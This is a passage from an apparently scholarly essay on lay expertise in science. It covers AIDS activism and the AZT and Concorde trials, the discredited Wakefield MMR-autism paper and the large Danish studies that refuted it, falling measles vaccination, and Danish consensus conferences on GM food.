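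Project Inform, a San Francisco organisation led by Martin Delaney, went further and ran its own study of compound Q, an extract of a Chinese cucumber plant, without oversight from the FDA or an ethics board. Delaney's group argued that patients were already taking the drug and that a study would at least put them under a doctor's supervision. Two participants fell into comas and died shortly after taking it, and the FDA halted the study. The agency later let Delaney resume with an ethics board in place, but compound Q never became an AIDS treatment. The group's argument for supervision was reasonable, since the alternative was unsupervised use, but it was not a reason to run the study without independent oversight.

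### Surrogate markers

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious disease after showing that it improved a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the company does not.

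People with HIV but no symptoms often stay well for years, so a trial that counts illnesses and deaths among them needs many participants and a long time. A laboratory test can show a drug's effect within weeks. Regulators already approved blood pressure drugs based on their effect on blood pressure, because earlier trials had shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

For HIV the leading candidate was the CD4 count. People with fewer CD4 cells die sooner, which makes the count a good predictor. To be a good surrogate it must meet a harder condition: when a drug raises the count, patients must also live longer or stay well longer. In 1989 Ross Prentice, one of the critics of the Woburn study, proposed a strict version of this condition:

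P(death | marker, treatment) = P(death | marker)

Once a doctor knows a patient's CD4 count, knowing whether the patient takes the drug should not change the estimate of the patient's risk. If this holds, the CD4 count reflects the drug's whole effect on survival, including harm from side effects.

A drug can improve a marker of disease and still harm patients. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers finally compared two of these drugs with placebo, they had to stop the trial in 1989 because the drugs more than doubled the number of deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular beats. A drug can also help patients without improving the marker. Interferon greatly helped people with a rare inherited immune disorder, yet laboratory tests of the affected cells did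 not improve.

### The Concorde trial

Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France tested AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Between October 1988 and October 1991, they randomly assigned 877 people to take AZT at once and 872 to take a placebo and start AZT only when they developed symptoms (Concorde Coordinating Committee, *Concorde*, 1994).

In 1989 American researchers stopped a similar trial early because, after about a year, fewer people on AZT had fallen ill. The Concorde researchers then let doctors start AZT in the deferred group if a patient's CD4 count stayed below 500. Eventually 418 people in the deferred group took AZT. Even so, before they developed symptoms, people in the immediate group spent 81 per cent of their time on AZT, compared with 16 per cent in the deferred group. Half the participants were followed for more than 3.3 years.

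| | Immediate AZT (877 people) | Deferred AZT (872 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count after three months | +20 | −9 |
| Developed AIDS or died | 176 | 171 |
| Died from any cause | 96 | 76 |
| Estimated survival at three years | 92% | 94% |
| Stopped the capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

AZT raised CD4 counts, and the gap of about 30 cells between the groups lasted for at least three years, but the drug did not reduce the number of people who developed AIDS or died. The researchers noted that if they had judged the treatment by how long CD4 counts took to fall to a given level, they might have stopped the trial early and wrongly declared early treatment a success.

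The higher number of deaths in the immediate group is weak evidence that AZT did harm. A difference of that size or larger, in either direction, would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. The reviewers also judged that 15 deaths in the immediate group and seven in the deferred group, including overdoses and accidents, were unlikely to be related to HIV or the drug.

The early benefit seen in the American trial also appeared in Concorde. Fewer people in the immediate group became ill during the first year, mostly with milder conditions short of AIDS, but the advantage then disappeared. The American researchers had stopped their trial while the benefit was visible, so they could not see clearly whether it would last.

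Concorde was just too small to rule out the benefit that the CD4 count predicted, so it was a weaker test of the count than people sometimes suppose. Counts fell by about 50 or 60 cells a year in both groups, so if the count were a perfect surrogate, the immediate group's lead of 30 cells should have delayed AIDS by about six months. About 18 per cent of the deferred group developed AIDS or died within three years, or roughly 3 per cent every six months, so about 15 per cent of the immediate group should have done so. That is a reduction of about one-sixth, which is within the trial's margin of error, from a reduction of 20 per cent to an increase of 22 per cent. The researchers suggested that the rise in CD4 cells might have been too small to matter, and that a drug with a larger effect on the count might do more for patients.

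Patients had some influence here too. The British working party included four lay members, and the researchers ended the blinded phase because participants and their doctors pressed to know who was taking what. The AZT manufacturer's representatives on the coordinating committee declined to endorse the report.

### The activists divide

Activists were already disagreeing about fast approval when the first results of Concorde came out in April 1993. In 1988 members of ACT UP had written that giving a placebo to seriously ill people was always unethical. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos when no treatment had been shown to work, and many called their earlier position naive. Several leading New York activists, including Harrington, had left ACT UP in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group, and they increasingly wanted evidence of how drugs affected illness and death.

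Spencer Cox set out their case in a report for the group (Cox 1995). He argued that companies had little reason to run large trials once the FDA would approve a drug on the basis of CD4 counts, because a large trial could only undermine the good results of a small one. His main example was ddC, which the FDA approved in 1992 for use with AZT despite conflicting evidence. (Epstein published a study of the ddC dispute in 1997.) Even the evidence for ddI was ambiguous, because its trial had compared long-term AZT users who switched to ddI with those who stayed on AZT. Donald Abrams, the San Francisco doctor who led the Community Consortium, said he could not tell whether patients had benefited from taking ddI or from stopping AZT.

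According to figures Cox quoted from an FDA official, about 70 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass the first phase, which mainly tests safety, and only 25 to 30 pass all three. Some activists wanted the FDA to license AIDS drugs right after the first phase if they showed any sign of working. If it had licensed all 70, between 40 and 45 would probably have been useless, harmful or otherwise not worth developing. Requiring an early sign of benefit would have improved these odds, but the figures support Cox's view that people should presume a new drug does not work until a trial shows otherwise.

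Cox's most quoted argument is less convincing. The statistician Thomas Fleming found that the CD4 count and patients' health moved in the same direction in only about 51 per cent of trials, which Cox compared to flipping a coin. But if the drugs in those trials did little for patients, chance would decide which group had fewer deaths, and the count would match the outcome about half the time even if it were a good surrogate in trials of a strong drug.

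Activists on the other side held that trials need only show that a drug has useful activity, what its side effects are and what dose to give. Patients and their doctors could then find out what worked for each person. But a patient who feels well on a drug cannot tell whether he would have felt as well without it. Still, a dying patient cannot wait three years for a trial's results, and he may reasonably accept worse odds than a healthy person would. Cox's side had to show that good evidence could be gathered faster.

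Cox suggested copying heart and cancer researchers, who had learned to recruit very large numbers of patients quickly into simple trials. The activist Rebecca Pringle Smith and several leading statisticians had made a similar proposal in a medical journal in 1992. The drug company Abbott soon ran a trial close to what Cox had asked for. It tested ritonavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, in 1,090 people with advanced HIV, and let them keep taking other medicines. After about seven months, 22 per cent of the people on ritonavir had developed a new AIDS illness or died, compared with 38 per cent of those on placebo. The FDA approved the drug in March 1996.

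Both sides could find support in what followed. Combinations of the new drugs cut the US death rate from HIV by almost half between 1996 and 1997, and accelerated approval had brought some of them to patients sooner. Early treatment eventually proved right as well. In 2015, researchers running the START trial reported that people who began combination therapy while their CD4 counts were still above 500 had less than half as many serious illnesses and deaths as people who waited. AZT alone had been too weak to produce this benefit. It is hard to say whether fast approval before 1996 prevented more deaths than it caused, partly because, as Cox complained, companies did not run the trials that would have settled the question.

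### Who was represented

As activists learned the science, they became less like the people they spoke for. Epstein, borrowing another scholar's terms, distinguished "lay expert" activists, who sat on committees, from "lay lay" activists, who did not. Some members suspected that the lay experts had become too taken with science, and others resented the access that white men had. These disputes contributed to formal splits in several cities. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the committee members, although he saw that their views had moved closer to the researchers'.

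The activists' change of mind about placebos looks more like learning than capture. They had good reasons for it, which Concorde strengthened. But the change made their claim to speak for patients harder to sustain. Epstein also doubted that they had any special vantage point when they turned to basic research on how HIV damages the immune system. Their knowledge of what it was like to be a patient in a trial has no obvious bearing on laboratory work.

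The most prominent activists were mostly well-educated, middle-class white men, and gay communities in large cities already had organisations, money and members who were doctors. People who injected drugs and poor women had far fewer of these advantages. Activists did campaign on their behalf, for wider entry to trials and for a definition of AIDS that covered the illnesses women with HIV get. In 1993 the National Academies still found little evidence that many people other than gay men were entering trials. Many Black Americans distrusted medical research because of the Tuskegee syphilis study, and some trial participants needed transport, child care or a translator.

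The parallel track for ddI had a similar fault. The drug was free, but patients or their insurers had to pay for the accompanying doctor's visits and laboratory tests, which shut out almost all poor patients. To help them, activists demanded that drugs be licensed even earlier, on less evidence, since insurers were more likely to pay for an approved drug.

Cox thought activists had neglected a simpler problem. While they argued over access to the latest drug, PCP was still the leading cause of AIDS illness and death in New York City in 1995, six years after the FDA approved pentamidine to prevent it.

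## Parents, the MMR vaccine and autism

AIDS patients could not tell from their own experience whether a drug was working, and in the 1990s some British parents could not tell from theirs whether the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. They had watched their children become autistic after the vaccination and concluded that it was responsible. They knew their children better than any doctor did, and most were sincere, but large studies have since found no evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

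The MMR vaccine contains weakened measles, mumps and rubella viruses. Britain introduced it in 1988, and children get the first dose soon after their first birthday. Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others. Doctors diagnose it from behaviour because there is no blood test for it. Perhaps a quarter of autistic children learn some words or gestures and then lose them, usually in their second year. Doctors call this loss regression.

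### Twelve children at the Royal Free Hospital

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998), a report on 12 children with bowel complaints who had lost skills such as speech. According to the report, the parents or the child's doctor had linked the first behavioural problems to MMR in eight cases, and these problems had begun an average of 6.3 days after the injection. The researchers suggested that an inflamed gut might let through fragments of food protein that disturbed the brain.

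In their 1998 Lancet paper, Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they "did not prove an association" between the MMR vaccine and the syndrome they described, and acknowledged that families who sought them out might not be typical. They compared the children's bowels with those of other children, but did not compare the vaccination histories of autistic and healthy children. More than 90 per cent of English two-year-olds had received MMR, so in a typical group of 12 autistic children, about 11 would have had it even if it was harmless.

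Andrew Wakefield, the lead author, was working for Richard Barr, a solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturers. According to the General Medical Council's *Determination on Serious Professional Misconduct (SPM) and sanction* (2010), Wakefield accepted £50,000 of legal aid money for research. He did not tell *The Lancet*'s editor about the money, the lawsuit or his patent on a product meant to eliminate the measles virus. The journalist Brian Deer put Wakefield's earnings from the lawsuit at £435,643 plus expenses. In *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed*, Deer (2011) also reported that Barr had asked his clients to get in touch if their children had certain bowel symptoms, and that campaigners against MMR sent other families to the hospital. The hospital's doctors were therefore bound to see children with both bowel trouble and parents worried about MMR.

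In 2004, ten of the 13 authors withdrew the claim about the vaccine, according to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*. The Lancet's *Retraction* (2010) withdrew the whole paper because it falsely stated that the children had been "consecutively referred" and that an ethics committee had approved the investigations. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wakefield dishonest and struck him off in May 2010. It also struck off John Walker-Smith, the senior clinician, but the High Court overturned that decision in 2012. Wakefield told the council's panel that he was proud of the position he had taken on the children's behalf, and he has denied fraud.

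### What the parents had reported

The council's reasons concerned money, ethics and the selection of the children. The charge that the paper misreported when the children's symptoms began comes from Deer, who compared it with medical records that the council had obtained and with what some of the parents told him. He found that the link in time grew tighter between the hospital's records and the published paper:

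| | Families blaming MMR | Longest interval to first symptoms | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 11 of 12 | 4 months | not given |
| Draft, six months before publication | 9 of 12 | 56 days | 14 days |
| Published paper | 8 of 12 | 14 days | 6.3 days |

The published version left out three families who blamed the vaccine, which made the link look stronger. Readers would find it harder to dismiss eight cases as coincidence when symptoms began within two weeks of the injection than to dismiss a case where they began four months later.

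Some parents' accounts of their children differed from the paper's. The father of child 11 learned from Deer that his son was in it, and objected that the boy's first symptom had not appeared a week after vaccination, as the paper reported. The hospital's own discharge summary dated the boy's decline from 13 months, a month before he received MMR. The mother of child 2 told Deer in 2003 that her son's head-banging had started about six months after the injection, whereas the paper gave two weeks. Her 2003 account isn't necessarily the more accurate one, since she was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and a hospital psychiatrist had recorded a different account from her in 1996. But child 11's records were made before anyone was arguing about the paper.

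Other parents connected the illness with the vaccine only later. The mother of child 12 did so four years after the vaccination, when another mother in the study made her suspicious of MMR. She told the council that "it suddenly seemed to fit into place". Such late suspicions can distort parents' memories of when symptoms began. The Woburn health survey had a similar weakness.

### Why the timing misleads

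Parents tend to notice autism in a child's second year, when children also get their first dose of MMR. *Vaccine Safety*, which reviewed claims of a link between the vaccine and autism, therefore found it unsurprising that parents saw one.

Some round numbers show how often coincidence alone would produce a convincing story. Suppose 600,000 children are born in a year and 1 in 200 of them, or 3,000, is later diagnosed with autism. Suppose a third of these children's parents, 1,000 families, date the first clear signs to the second year of life, and that the dates are spread evenly over that year. If 900 of the 1,000 children have the vaccine at between 12 and 15 months, and it is harmless, the number whose signs appear in the fortnight after the injection will be about

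900 × 14/365 ≈ 35

That is 35 families a year, or about 350 in the decade between the vaccine's introduction and Wakefield's paper. Each would have seen a healthy child begin to change within two weeks of the injection. If parents allow three months instead of two weeks, the number rises to about 225 a year. A solicitor who advertised for such families could easily have found eight.

The vaccine might still have caused some of these cases. If it did, more children would show signs in the fortnight after the injection than in other fortnights, perhaps 100 instead of 35. A family can't see this difference, because it has one child and one date. Someone has to collect all the cases in an area, including those that began before the vaccination or long after it. (The chance clusters of disease described in the section on Woburn raise a similar problem, with places instead of dates.)

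In a 1999 study in *The Lancet*, Brent Taylor and colleagues identified 498 autistic children in north London and found that regression was no more common in the months after MMR than at other times. The one peak they found was in the number of parents who first became concerned within six months of the injection. They traced it to parents' habit of giving 18 months, a round figure, as the age when they began to worry. That age falls about five months after a typical first dose.

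The date when parents first notice signs of autism can be a poor guide to when it begins. Sally Ozonoff and colleagues (2010) observed infants from the age of six months, some of whom were later diagnosed with autism. At six months, those later diagnosed smiled and looked at faces about as much as the others. By 12 months, before most children have had MMR, they were doing so less, yet most of their parents did not report any loss of skills. Slow changes are hard to see from day to day, so parents can date them from a distinct event, such as an injection followed by a fever.

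### The Danish studies

Denmark gives every resident a number that links vaccination records to hospital diagnoses, so researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children without relying on parents' memories. Two studies covered nearly every child born in the country over two periods. Each reported the autism rate among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children.

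| | Madsen and colleagues (2002) | Hviid and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of birth | 1991–1998 | 1999–2010 |
| Children | 537,303 | 657,461 |
| Children diagnosed with autism | 316 (and 422 with related disorders) | 6,517 |
| Ratio of autism rates | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.68 to 1.24 | 0.85 to 1.02 |

Neither study found that vaccinated children were more likely to be autistic. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of a later autism scare, reports that the 2019 study also found no relationship when it looked separately at children with a higher risk of autism, such as those with an autistic sibling.

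The intervals show which effects the studies can exclude. Suppose a quarter of autistic children regress, and the vaccine causes all of those cases. Then for every 75 cases among unvaccinated children there would be 100 among the same number of vaccinated children, a ratio of 1.33. Both intervals end below this, so the studies rule out the vaccine as the usual cause of regressive autism. But if it caused only one in 20 of the regressive cases, the ratio would be about 1.01, which lies within the 2019 interval. That interval's upper limit of 1.02 allows a 2 per cent increase in cases. Since about 1 per cent of the Danish children had a diagnosis, this would be about one extra case for every 5,000 children vaccinated. No study of any size could lower this limit to zero extra cases.

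The comparison could also be slightly biased. Parents already worried about a child's development may put off the vaccine, which would leave more autistic children in the unvaccinated group and make MMR look safer than it is. Only about 5 per cent of children in the later study were unvaccinated, so a few such families would slightly affect the result. They could hide a small risk, but not one large enough to account for most regression.

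### The dispute within science studies

Collins and Evans wrote *The Third Wave of Science Studies* partly in response to the revolt against MMR. They regard the revolt as an example of the problem of extension, which is the question of how far to widen participation in technical decisions. Collins and colleagues argued that the parents lacked the kind of specialist knowledge that the sheep farmers and AIDS activists had. They also complained that prominent scholars in science and technology studies had endorsed the parents' view and never reconsidered it. In their 2025 reply to critics, they named Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Brian Wynne as leaders of this group.

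The evidence that Collins and colleagues give does not fully support the charge. They rely on their own experience of conference debates, including notes that Evans took at a 2008 workshop at Lancaster University. According to these notes, Wynne and the philosopher Jerry Ravetz said that parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others were unreasonably dismissing them. A person can believe this and also believe that the vaccine is safe. The reply also quotes a talk in which Jasanoff called the authority of expert institutions political, but the quoted passage does not mention MMR.

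Collins and colleagues also cite two papers from 2005 as taking a similar view. *"MMR talk" and vaccination choices*, by Mike Poltorak, Melissa Leach and colleagues, examines how mothers in Brighton decided about the vaccine. The mothers considered their experiences of giving birth, illnesses in the family, their own child's particular weaknesses and how health staff had treated them. The paper questions the deficit model on which officials relied. Leach's *MMR mobilisation* describes parents who believed the vaccine had injured their children. These parents wanted doctors to investigate their individual children, but officials answered with statistics about whole populations. Neither paper tested whether MMR causes autism, so they help explain why parents hesitated but don't show that they were right to.

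In 1998 it was reasonable for parents to ask whether the MMR vaccine could cause autism. The British government had stopped using two brands of MMR in 1992 because their mumps component caused meningitis, usually mild, in roughly one child in 11,000. Another unknown side effect was therefore conceivable, and nobody had yet published a large study of MMR and autism. The research that parents asked for was useful, and researchers carried it out.

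The epidemiologists had much better evidence for their answer than the parents had for theirs. A scholar in 1998 had good reason to defend the parents' question. By 2008, anyone who still thought that others were unreasonably dismissing it needed to say which part the studies had left open. One possibility was a rare effect in a few susceptible children, but the parents were no better able than the epidemiologists to detect it.

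Collins and colleagues overstate their case when they call seeing symptoms soon after an injection "statistically meaningless". One family's observation is meaningless in that sense, but doctors can find a real harm by collecting many such reports and comparing their number with the number expected by chance. In 1999 the United States suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after a small number of reports that infants had developed a blocked bowel soon after receiving it, and follow-up studies confirmed the danger. The parents' observations about MMR could have been an early report of harm, but they lost their value as evidence when a researcher selected the families and the intervals.

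### Vaccination and the return of measles

The fall in vaccination was largely confined to MMR. The table gives the percentage of children in England vaccinated by their second birthday. The last row comes from NHS statistics and the rest from a briefing for the UK Parliament.

| Year | MMR | Diphtheria |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 92 | 96 |
| 1997–98 | 91 | 96 |
| 1998–99 | 88 | 95 |
| 2000–01 | 87 | 95 |
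| 2002–03 | 82 | 94 |
| 2003–04 | 80 | about 93 |

Parents still had their children vaccinated, but more of them refused or postponed MMR. Wakefield's paper was only part of the reason. Most of the children counted in 1998–99 had reached the usual age for MMR before his paper appeared, so either some parents were already hesitating or those who were running late never caught up. Newspapers contributed too. According to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*, uptake dropped significantly in the area served by the *South Wales Evening Post* after the newspaper ran a three-month campaign against MMR.

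Each year group had just under 600,000 children, so a fall of 12 percentage points left nearly 70,000 more two-year-olds a year without the vaccine. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so outbreaks die out only when more than 1 − 1/15, or about 93 per cent, of people are immune. One dose protects about 95 per cent of those who get it. At 80 per cent uptake, about 76 per cent of a year group would be immune, and a child with measles would infect 15 × 0.24, or between three and four others, if these children mixed only with each other. A second dose and older people's immunity reduce this number, but measles could still spread among these children once they were at school.

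Deer reported in *News investigation nails a vaccine crisis* that uptake had recovered to 91.2 per cent by 2011–12. But many older children had still not been vaccinated, and measles cases rose steeply in 2013 among adolescents who had missed the vaccine between 1998 and 2003. Deer also argued that the fall in uptake was a natural test of Wakefield's theory, and that the theory failed it because autism diagnoses kept rising. This is much weaker evidence than the Danish comparison. Even if MMR doubled the risk of autism, a drop in uptake from 92 to 80 per cent would reduce autism cases by only about 6 per cent, and doctors were diagnosing autism more readily every year.

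The retraction did not end the paper's influence either. In 2012 a court in Rimini accepted an Italian family's claim that MMR had caused their child's autism, after an expert appointed by the court cited the paper. *Giving Bad Science the Stamp of Approval* notes that the ruling had an enormous effect on Italian opinion, although a higher court overturned it.

England had 2,911 laboratory-confirmed cases of measles in 2024, the most since 2012, and in January 2026 the World Health Organization announced that the United Kingdom had lost its measles-free status. According to the Health Protection Report's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026), 87.9 per cent of two-year-olds had received a first dose of MMR in 2025–26, down from a recent peak of 91.6 per cent in 2016–17. Unlike the fall in MMR uptake around 2000, this one extends to other vaccines.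 Uptake of the main infant vaccine, which protects against diphtheria and five other diseases, has dropped 2.8 percentage points from its peak. MMR uptake was 91.0 per cent in the least deprived areas and 84.3 per cent in the most deprived, so difficulty in getting to a clinic may now matter as much as fear of autism.

A measles outbreak that began in West Texas in January 2025 had caused 762 cases when the state's health department declared it over in August. Two unvaccinated children died. The CDC counted more than 2,000 cases nationally that year, the most since the early 1990s. In June, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long promoted a link between vaccines and autism, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

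In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines do. For MMR this is correct only in the sense that no study can rule out an effect too small to detect, and by that standard nobody could call any food or medicine harmless. Evidence on some other infant vaccines is thinner, but the page omitted the limits that the Danish studies had placed on the size of any MMR effect. When the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for all children in January 2026, MMR remained on it.

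## Danish consensus conferences and Britain's GM debate

From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, ran consensus conferences, in which about 15 lay people did background reading, spent two weekends preparing, questioned experts in public, and wrote a joint report. The board deliberately looked for people who, unlike the parents who blamed MMR for their children's autism, had no particular interest in the subject. In 2003 the British government instead invited the whole country to discuss genetically modified (GM) crops. Both exercises raised questions that scientific assessors had treated as outside their job, but there is little sign that either turned up a hazard that scientists had missed.

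### How a consensus conference works

Denmark adapted the consensus conference from an American model, which began in 1977 as a way for panels of experts to assess medical technologies (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). The Danish Board of Technology put lay people on the panel instead and had the experts answer their questions.

Richard Sclove, a campaigner for public participation who initiated the first American consensus conference in 1997, describes the procedure in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). The Board chose a topic that parliament was about to deal with and that combined disputed science with ethics and policy. It avoided topics as narrow as the toxicity of one chemical or as broad as a national environmental strategy, so it left the usual work of a risk assessor to others. Members of parliament could also ask for a conference, according to *Consensus Conferences*,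 an encyclopedia entry. A steering committee then oversaw the work. It might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a member of the Board's staff.

To find the lay panel, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Applicants sent a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for taking part. From the 100 to 200 who typically replied, the Board picked about 15 who roughly matched the Danish population in background. It turned away anyone who already knew much about the topic or had a specific interest in it. The panels included office workers, factory workers and rubbish collectors as well as graduates, but all had been interested enough to apply.

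On the first preparatory weekend, a neutral facilitator helped the panel discuss a background paper and start writing questions. The Board then recruited experts to answer them, including scientists, ethicists and representatives of industry, unions and environmental groups. On the second weekend the panel refined its questions, and the experts prepared short answers in plain language.

The Board usually held the four-day conference in the parliament building, though it held its 1995 conference on gene therapy in a Copenhagen theatre. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day the panel cross-examined the experts, then sent them away and began writing its report. It finished the report, typically 15 to 30 pages, by the end of the third day. On the last morning the experts could correct factual mistakes but not comment on anything else. The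 panel then presented the report to the press, and the Board publicised it through leaflets, videos and local debates.

### Fourteen citizens on GM food

In March 1999 seven women and seven men met to consider GM food, which was starting to reach Danish supermarkets. Their report is available in an Italian translation, the Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999). They questioned 13 experts: five from universities or research institutes, three from regulators, four from campaigning or consumer groups, and one from a food ingredients company.

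The panel asked them ten questions. Some were about ordinary hazards, such as inserted genes spreading to wild plants, GM food causing allergies, and toxins from the crops building up in the soil. Others were about how to prevent a few companies from controlling the market, whether developing countries would benefit, who should pay for any damage, and whether it is ethical to patent a plant or make it infertile.

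The panel was cautious but not hostile. It accepted the experts' view that GM food had no current effect on fertility or the immune system. It thought GM food might pose some health risk, mainly from toxins, allergens, changes in nutritional value and genes for antibiotic resistance, but could not tell whether this risk was greater than for other new foods. (Plant engineers often inserted an antibiotic resistance gene as a marker to identify the cells that had taken up the new DNA.) The panel recommended strict, case-by-case regulation, with animal feeding tests and a wide safety margin. Each approval would last at most seven years before a review. The panel also wanted labels to state whether producers had used gene technology at any stage, even if no trace of it could be detected in the food.

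Several of the panel's points would have been useful to an assessor. Some GM crops produce Bt toxin, an insecticide that occurs naturally in a soil bacterium. Farmers who grow them need to plant ordinary crops nearby, so that insects without resistance survive and breed with resistant ones. The panel doubted that this would work on Denmark's small fields. Like the farmworkers who objected to the British pesticides committee, it was asking whether a safety measure would work where people would have to use it. The panel also asked how much toxin the crops made compared with the pesticide that farmers would otherwise spray, and the experts could not give a clear figure. The amount alone would not have settled much, because a gram of Bt toxin is far less dangerous to most animals than a gram of many sprayed insecticides.

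The panel was less convincing on the economics. It wanted patents to last only five years, but World Trade Organization rules require at least 20. It argued that "traitor" genes, which let a seed company control whether a plant's traits or seeds work, would strengthen monopolies and should be banned. The panel also worried about GM crops spreading, which such genes might prevent, but its report didn't mention this trade-off.

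The panel was more perceptive about the experts, who disagreed sharply about how dangerous the environmental effects might be. It concluded that their reasons were ideological as well as scientific. Some expected irreversible damage, while others believed unwanted genes would die out naturally. Although the lay panel could not determine which side was right, it could tell parliament that the experts' confidence depended partly on their outlook.

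### Documented and claimed influence

Participedia, an online database of participation projects, has no information on whether the 1999 recommendations entered policy, but some later decisions resembled them. In March 2000 the government issued a report on ethics and gene technology that proposed a forum to advise on the ethics of GM plants and food. The panel had asked for a council on gene ethics that would also take part in approvals. When parliament debated the report that April, the Social Democrats' spokeswoman, Pernille Blach Hansen, welcomed the forum. According to the official record, Folketingstidende's *Forhandling om redegørelse nr. R 13* (2000), she traced her party's ethical demands to a policy paper the party had published the year before. Jens Kirk, of the liberal party Venstre, thought school lessons would be better than a citizens' council, and asked why the government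 opposed sterile plants when they might stop pollen from spreading.

Other policies that resembled the panel's recommendations also have other explanations. In 2001 the European Union revised its rules to limit GM approvals to ten years, require monitoring and begin phasing out antibiotic resistance markers that could do harm, but the European Commission had proposed the revision a year before the panel met. In 2004 Denmark set up a compensation fund that GM farmers paid into. The panel had suggested a fund financed by producers to cover damage to health and the environment, whereas this one compensated neighbouring farmers for lost income. The government went further than the panel had recommended in June 1999, when Denmark joined several other countries in blocking new EU approvals until the rules improved.

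Supporters claim more for the conferences of the late 1980s. According to Sclove, they influenced parliament to restrict genetic screening by employers and insurers, to exclude GM animals from a biotechnology research programme, and to ban the irradiation of all food except dry spices. Parliament did take these decisions after the conferences. But *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, in The Scientist, reports that it had already banned the release of genetically engineered organisms, except in special cases approved by the environment minister. That law passed in 1986, a year before the first consensus conference. A parliament already cautious about gene technology might have refused to fund GM animals even if no lay panel had advised it.

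The best evidence of the conferences' influence comes from Joss (1998), who surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He found that they generally appreciated the conferences, and several pulled the reports from their office shelves to show him, according to Sclove. This shows that they kept and valued the reports, but not that a report changed anyone's vote. Joss concluded that participation helps parliament's own assessment of technology but cannot replace it.

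Sclove also cites a 1991 European study which found that a larger share of Danes than of other Europeans understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy. By then the Board had also been subsidising local debates about biotechnology, more than 600 by the early 1990s, so panels of 15 people are unlikely to explain the whole difference. By 1995 about 35 per cent of Danes had heard of consensus conferences.

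Sometimes the reports had no visible effect. In 2003 a panel examined environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air. Its report drew so little interest that parliament's environment group did not discuss it. The Board's project coordinator told the sociologist Anders Blok that this was unusual and disappointing. In *Experts on public trial* (2007), Blok suggested that the government had already committed itself to environmental economics.

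### Who chooses the experts

Blok attended the 2003 conference and compared the experts' talks with the panel's report. The panel heard 19 experts, nine of them economists. It accepted environmental economics as a useful tool on certain conditions. Its slogan was "money isn't everything – our environment is precious".

Two experts apparently had far more influence than the rest. An environmental sociologist who had worked with the economists' survey methods argued that these methods treat people as consumers rather than citizens. Parts of her talk on this point and on ethics appeared almost word for word in the panel's report. A well-known natural scientist spoke about dangers nobody had yet thought to look for, and the panel made the precautionary principle prominent in its conclusions. Others raised moral objections, but Blok thought the economists could easily dismiss them as vague. The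 two influential experts could handle the economists' technical arguments, which means that, in Collins and Evans's terms, they had at least interactional expertise in economics.

If a panel's report follows its most persuasive experts this closely, whoever draws up the list of experts largely determines which hazards the panel can find. Accounts differ on who drew up this list. Sclove writes that the Board assembled the experts to suit the panel's questions. Blok writes that the citizens chose from suggestions compiled by the steering committee, which he calls the planning committee. Either way, the panel was unlikely to hear from anyone the Board or the committee had not thought of. Blok found it curious that nobody had invited an ecological economist, who would have questioned the idea of treating nature as capital.

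The Board also influenced the question. To avoid a quarrel between supporters and opponents, it asked about the strengths and weaknesses of environmental economics, and the briefing material assumed that its use would grow. Blok thought these choices helped produce the panel's answer of "yes, but", though he did not accuse the Board of bias.

The need to agree may have hidden disagreements within the panel. Perko (2025) explains in an evaluation of the method that the consensus is not supposed to come from a majority vote or from bargaining. The 1999 report contained only conclusions the members could agree on. It covers patents, ethics, liability, farming and foreign aid, and describes disputes among the experts but none among the 14 citizens. They may have agreed on all this, or they may have left out whatever they disagreed about. Sclove says that panels could list their remaining disagreements,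 but the deliberations were private, and Blok found no records of the 2003 deliberations that would show how often members kept quiet. Any unreported disagreement is a loss to someone looking for hazards, because one member with a good reason to worry may be more useful than 13 who are satisfied. A short minority statement would have solved this problem.

### Conferences in other countries

By 2010 organisers had used the method in at least 16 other countries. In Britain, the Science Museum and a research council that funded biotechnology held a conference on plant biotechnology in 1994. According to Times Higher Education, sixteen lay people spent two weekends reducing the subject to seven questions, then put them to experts over three days in front of an audience. The panel gave plant biotechnology qualified support. The Open University's *Consensus conferences*, from a course on science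 and the public, presents the conference as an experimental alternative to the deficit model. But no parliamentary body had commissioned it, and no decision depended on its report. Danish panels had at least a chance of being useful to legislators because the Board was linked to parliament. That link was much harder for organisers abroad to copy than the weekends and the hearings.

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares conferences on GM food held in Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999, whose shared timing made a useful natural experiment. The Danish and Australian panels both wanted clear labels and thought that approvals should take account of ethics. Their agreement is unlikely to be an accident of who was on each panel, so these concerns were probably widespread. But the panels had also read and heard much the same international dispute,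 which may explain some of the agreement.

### The Board after it lost its state funding

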